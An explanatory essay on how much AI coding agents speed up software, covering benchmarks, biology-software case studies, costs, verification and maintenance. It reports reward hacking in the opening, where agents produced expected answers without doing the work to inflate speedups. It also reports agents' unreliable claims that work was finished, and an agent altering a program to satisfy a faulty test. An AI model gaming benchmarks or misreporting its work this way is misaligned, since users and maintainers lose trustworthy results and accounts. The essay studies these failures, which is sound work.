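These figures leave out the shortcuts the researchers caught. In the first round, some programs had measured speedups of over 100x, and one reached 493x, while the highest verified result was 23x. An automatic screen flagged suspicious programs, and a performance expert then read the code and the record of the agent's work. This review confirmed seven shortcuts, six by GPT-5.5 and one by Kimi K2.6. Four of them produced the expected answers without doing the work. The researchers threw out one result and repeated the other six tasks under stricter rules. One rule required a dictionary lookup to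 return the value the program had stored, instead of calculating it from the key. The audit covered only suspicious cases, so smaller shortcuts may remain in the averages.

### Why mature code gains less

Sehgal and colleagues collected 957 cases in which expert developers had sped up one of 70 scientific Python projects, such as pandas or scikit-learn. For 108 of these cases, they gave agents the code from before the change. The agents' average speedups ranged from 1.03x to 1.10x, while the developers' changes averaged 1.10x. In a case-by-case comparison, every agent did slightly worse than the developers.

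These averages are low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. Each case has about 265 benchmarks, and the score is the geometric mean over all of them, including any that the change doesn't affect. If a change makes 10 benchmarks 10x faster and leaves the other 255 alone, the score is

10^(10/265) ≈ 1.09.

Someone who relies on one of those ten functions would get a 10x speedup from a change that scores 1.09x. The averages in *FORMULACODE* and *PERFOPT-Bench* therefore exaggerate the difference between mature and deliberately slow code.

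Agents were much further behind experts on an earlier benchmark, which has less of this dilution because it uses one workload per task. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites the benchmark's result (Ma and colleagues, 2025) that agents' speedups were less than 0.23 times the experts' on 498 tasks. At that ratio, if an expert made code 10x faster, an agent would make it less than 2.3x faster.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect smaller speedups in mature code. Its developers have usually fixed the obvious waste, and nobody knows whether a large improvement is still possible. A change also has to preserve every feature that people use. Sehgal and colleagues found some evidence that improvements run out. Experts' changes gave a 1.11x speedup in the least popular fifth of the projects but 1.08x in the second most popular fifth, where the agents also did worst. The pattern is uneven, though,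 because the agents did better in the most popular fifth.

The agents beat the experts at dividing work among processor cores and at handling it in batches. They did much worse when the expert had moved work out of Python into compiled or vectorized code. Woolf avoided this weakness by having agents write everything in Rust from the start.

His crates fall between the two kinds of code because they had no planted bottlenecks but hadn't been through years of optimization. They also had no users yet, so an agent could replace any part of the design. A speedup of several times over the agent's own first draft is therefore plausible for a similar project, but you can't infer much from it about how the crate will compare with an established library.

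Newer models have overtaken the ones tested in both benchmarks. Sehgal and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 Coder, which all predate the improvement that many programmers noticed in November 2025. Cui and colleagues tested theirs in May 2026. Neither study included Opus 5.5, which at least doubled the speed of 22 of the 32 applications in Accelerate Bench. The 1.1x from *FORMULACODE* is therefore probably too low for current agents.

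### Results on software that people already use

Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, collected eight projects in which researchers used agents to improve scientific software, mostly for biology. OpenAI, which sells a coding agent, led the report. The contributors measured their own results, and failed projects had little chance of being included. These are the main speed results, with reductions in running time converted to speedups:

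| Program | What changed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| hifiasm (assembles genomes) | Edits to the slowest parts of the C code | 1.34x on synthetic data, 1.17x on human data |
| HI.SIM (simulates DNA sequencing) | A few small edits | 1.45x |
| FastQC (checks data quality) | Rewrite in Rust | 3x |
| Trim Galore (prepares sequencing data) | Rewrite | 7x |
| HelixForge (adds mutations to test data) | New design for the GPU | 60x |
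| RustQC (checks data quality) | One program replaces 15 | 63x |

The direct edits to hifiasm and HI.SIM gave less than 1.5x. The larger gains first came from rewrites or new designs, although the original Java version of FastQC later also reached 3x. RustQC is fast partly because it reads the data once instead of passing it through 15 separate tools, which cut disk traffic from 2.5 terabytes to 0.1 terabytes. However, the old time of 15 hours and 34 minutes is the sum of the tools' separate running times, so a laboratory that ran several of them at once would see a smaller improvement.

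Luu's gain of about 7% on representative ripgrep searches was smaller still, but it took him only a few minutes of typing. These cases are too few to establish a typical gain. Someone asking for limited changes to a mature program would be safer planning for a gain well below 2x, though FastQC shows a larger one is possible.

### What it costs

Tokens may be the smallest expense. SkyPilot's experiment on llama.cpp cost $29, and Luu reports in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* that GPT-6 Astra can write a working version of the compression program zstd for about $1. Woolf paid $100 a month for his plan, and Luu paid $200. A cheaper model doesn't necessarily save money. Sehgal and colleagues found that higher-priced models gave better results for their cost, partly because weaker models used more tokens.

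Machine time varies from hours to weeks. The agents in Accelerate Bench had eight hours per program, while Luu's agent worked on his regex engine for a month. A long run can tie up a computer that someone needs for other work, because nothing else should run on it during benchmarks.

A user whose agent has stopped improving the code has to decide whether another session is worth paying for. Cui and colleagues tested this on two of their programs. When an agent stopped, it wrote a summary of what it had tried, and a new session continued from the summary and the improved code. The table shows how much faster the second session made the program:

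| First session | Second session | Data engine | Machine-learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.15x | 1.20x |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2.48x | 1.42x |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.35x | 1.02x |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 1.38x | 1.79x |

All eight second sessions made the code faster, and Opus added more speed than GPT-5.5 whichever model had gone first. Woolf uses Codex and then Opus. That order made the data engine 3.9x faster overall and the machine-learning program 15.3x faster, while using Opus twice made them 3.3x and 17.1x faster. Using Opus twice may therefore work about as well as using models from two companies.

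Eight single runs are too few to settle the question, especially since the researchers didn't compare them with one longer session. The results also vary widely. Opus in Claude Code made the same data engine 23x faster in the main test, but its first sessions in these runs reached only 1.65x and 2.39x. If a result is disappointing, it may be worth starting again from the original code before giving up.

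Human checking usually takes the most work. In seven of the eight projects that Li and colleagues describe, people spent most of their effort deciding what counted as correct and investigating differences. The agents' reports that the work was finished were unreliable. Often a first version appeared quickly and the last few errors took longest, because they showed up only on large, real datasets. Danjou reports that even the cautious port at Mergify took a month of review.

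The tests need checking too. In the HelixForge project, a faulty test reported a nonexistent imbalance in the output, and the agent changed the program to correct it.

The exception was HI.SIM, where the person did almost nothing after the first prompt. The new program had to produce exactly the same bytes as the old one, so the agent could check every change automatically. A program with exact, repeatable output is therefore a good first project. UMAP is a much harder one, because someone has to judge the maps it produces.

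### When the time saved repays the work

If a job takes time T and becomes s times faster, each run saves T × (1 − 1/s). The number of runs needed to repay the human time H is therefore

H / (T × (1 − 1/s)).

In the timings for UMAP-MLX, umap-learn took 81 seconds on 70,000 rows. If an agent wrote a crate that was 10x faster, each run would save about 73 seconds, and it would take about 197 runs to save the four hours spent checking it. A data scientist who makes several maps a day would get there within a few months, but someone who makes one a month would need about 16 years.

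You can use the same formula to decide when to stop optimizing. Going from 10x to 20x saves only another 4 seconds per run, so it would take about 3,500 runs to save the time spent on four more hours of checking. An agent's report of "2x faster" sounds as impressive here as it does for any earlier doubling, even though there is little time left to save.

A gain too small to justify a day of an expert's work can be worth a few minutes of typing. For Luu, a 7% gain on a one-minute search saves about 4 seconds, so about 76 such searches would save the five minutes he spent typing, if he did no further checking.

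These examples treat an hour of waiting as equal to an hour of work, which overstates the benefit if the user does something else in the meantime. They also count only one user. Li and colleagues estimate that RustQC could save 1.2 to 3.7 million processor hours a year if everyone who submits RNA sequencing data to a large European archive used it. The estimate is rough, but it shows why small gains in a popular library can justify much more checking than large gains in a personal script.

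### Who will maintain the code

Optimizing code for speed often makes it harder to maintain. To speed up a simple loop, an agent may write separate versions for small inputs, large inputs and processors with different SIMD instructions. If the original formula contained a mistake, someone has to correct it in every version. Woolf saw in his 2025 experiment that the optimized code became much harder to read.

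Some improvements take little time to review. On claude.ai, highlighting a block of code could freeze the page for about a second. Help Net Security reports that a single em dash or similar punctuation mark made the browser store the whole reply in a format that the highlighter processed more slowly. The fix changed twenty lines, which an engineer can review in a few minutes.

Programmers traditionally avoid optimizing early because it can make code hard to read, which slows down later work. Woolf suggests that readability may matter less with agents, since people who use them already accept understanding the code only roughly. If an agent can maintain code that its user can't read, the code mainly needs to be readable to the agent.

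Woolf's own physics simulation is a counterexample. It depends on rapier, a crate that calculates how objects move and collide. Woolf asked Opus 4.5 to upgrade rapier to version 0.32.0, which had major changes to the underlying mathematics, and the simulation began to crash. The errors seemed to come from rapier itself, and version 0.31.0 worked. To report the bug, he needed a minimal program that reproduced the crash, but he could not write one because he had built the simulation entirely with an agent. He also could not rule out that Opus had misused a new feature it had little information about.

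Woolf could keep using version 0.31.0, but he would miss later improvements, and rapier's developers never got a usable report. A newer agent might have produced one by deleting parts of the simulation until only the code that caused the crash remained, since it can test each deletion automatically. But someone still has to confirm that the remaining program uses rapier correctly, or the developers may spend hours investigating an agent's mistake.

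More people are likely to end up in this position. Ronacher argues that because agents remove the need to learn a language, programmers increasingly choose demanding ones such as Rust and Zig in the hope of fast, small programs. His example is Cloudflare's Git engine, which is written in Zig and compiles to about 100 kilobytes. He also sees people attempting custom network drivers and even cryptography, which experts used to discourage beginners from writing. He expects more bad software as a result, but also more developers who care about speed. He doesn't discuss who will repair these programs when a dependency changes.

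One answer is to write software that doesn't need to last or suit anyone else. Luu argues that optimization now takes so little effort that developers can fit a program to one person's workload. He used to reject tricky changes that gained 2% because checking them would take days, but he now estimates that the human time required has often fallen by a factor of 1,000 or more. He quotes Marc Brooker, who expects software fitted to "a particular workload rather than a class of workloads" and warns that such software will bring its own risks.

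A program with one user is easier to maintain, because it needs fewer features and has an obvious fallback. If Luu's version of ripgrep breaks, he can return to the standard one. He estimates that his regex engine, his ripgrep and a faster Rust compiler took him a few hours in total, instead of a year or more. But he describes their quality as "works for me" and says that making any of them into a product would take much more work. He also finds that models' ability to build software is growing faster than their ability to check it, which makes ambitious projects harder to trust.

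### Using, contributing, keeping or discarding the result

Replacing an established library for other people requires the most evidence. The new crate should match the library on real data, keep its speed on a holdout benchmark, and beat the best alternative under equal settings. Even a very close match may not be enough. The rustar-aligner project rewrote STAR, a program that matches RNA fragments called reads to a genome. On 10,000 yeast reads, the two programs agreed on 99.88% of paired-end results. At that rate, they would disagree on about 218,000 of 186 million reads. A biologist would need to know whether those disagreements were harmless or concentrated in a few important genes.

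The crate also needs a maintainer. The contributors who rewrote STAR gave the new program to a consortium so that it would not depend on one person. Li and colleagues warn that easy rewrites could divide users among many similar tools that no one has checked thoroughly. The case for replacing STAR was unusually strong because its developers no longer actively maintained it, and replacing umap-learn or xgboost would require a stronger reason.

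It is safer to move to the new code gradually and keep the old library available. Anthropic's engineers put risky changes to claude.ai behind nearly 200 temporary switches and tried the riskiest on employees first. They merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks and reported no rollbacks or incidents that affected customers.

Contributing the improvement to the existing library avoids dividing users and leaves maintenance with people who know the code. This can work even if the agent wrote its version in another language. The Java version of FastQC got its 3x speedup when contributors applied improvements they had found while rewriting it in Rust. Someone with a fast UMAP crate could look for an algorithmic improvement that umap-learn could adopt without using Rust.

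The maintainers need a small change that passes the existing tests. They also need timings from before and after, because a plausible explanation doesn't show that the change made the code faster. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 65 Java tasks in which about a third of the plausible patches from language models had no measurable benefit. It also cites an experiment on 81 performance bugs in .NET software, where an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it had to benchmark its own fix.

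Agents may have become better at supplying evidence for their changes. In an earlier pilot by Peng and colleagues, 45.7% of agents' performance pull requests described how the change was validated, compared with 63.6% of people's. In their larger study, agents included evidence about as often as people did, though the two studies used different samples. Maintainers still accepted fewer of the agents' changes, so it makes sense to ask maintainers whether they want a change before preparing it.

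The timings should cover the library's whole benchmark suite, because a change can speed up one function and slow down another. Not every benchmark has to improve, although Woolf required this. In the tests by Sehgal and colleagues, the experts' changes produced the highest overall speedup despite making some workloads considerably slower. Maintainers can decide whether such a trade is worthwhile only if the contributor shows them the slower results.

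Private use requires much less. The user needs to know that the answers are right and that the program is faster on their own data. They should also keep the old library to check surprising results. Overfitting to the benchmark matters less if the benchmark is the user's own workload. A wrong answer still matters just as much if it goes into a publication or a business decision, so a private UMAP crate is better suited to exploring data than to producing final results.

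The user should discard the code if the speed gain disappears on holdout data, if nobody can explain an important difference in the output, or if checking the code would take more time than it saves. Even then, the benchmarks and tests can help with the next attempt, and Woolf thinks people can learn from how an agent made code fast even if adopting the code would be risky. A rewrite can also expose faults in the original. Luu says that the developer of pgrust, a Rust version of the database Postgres, tested it so thoroughly that he found several bugs in Postgres itself, including an overflow in its handling of money.
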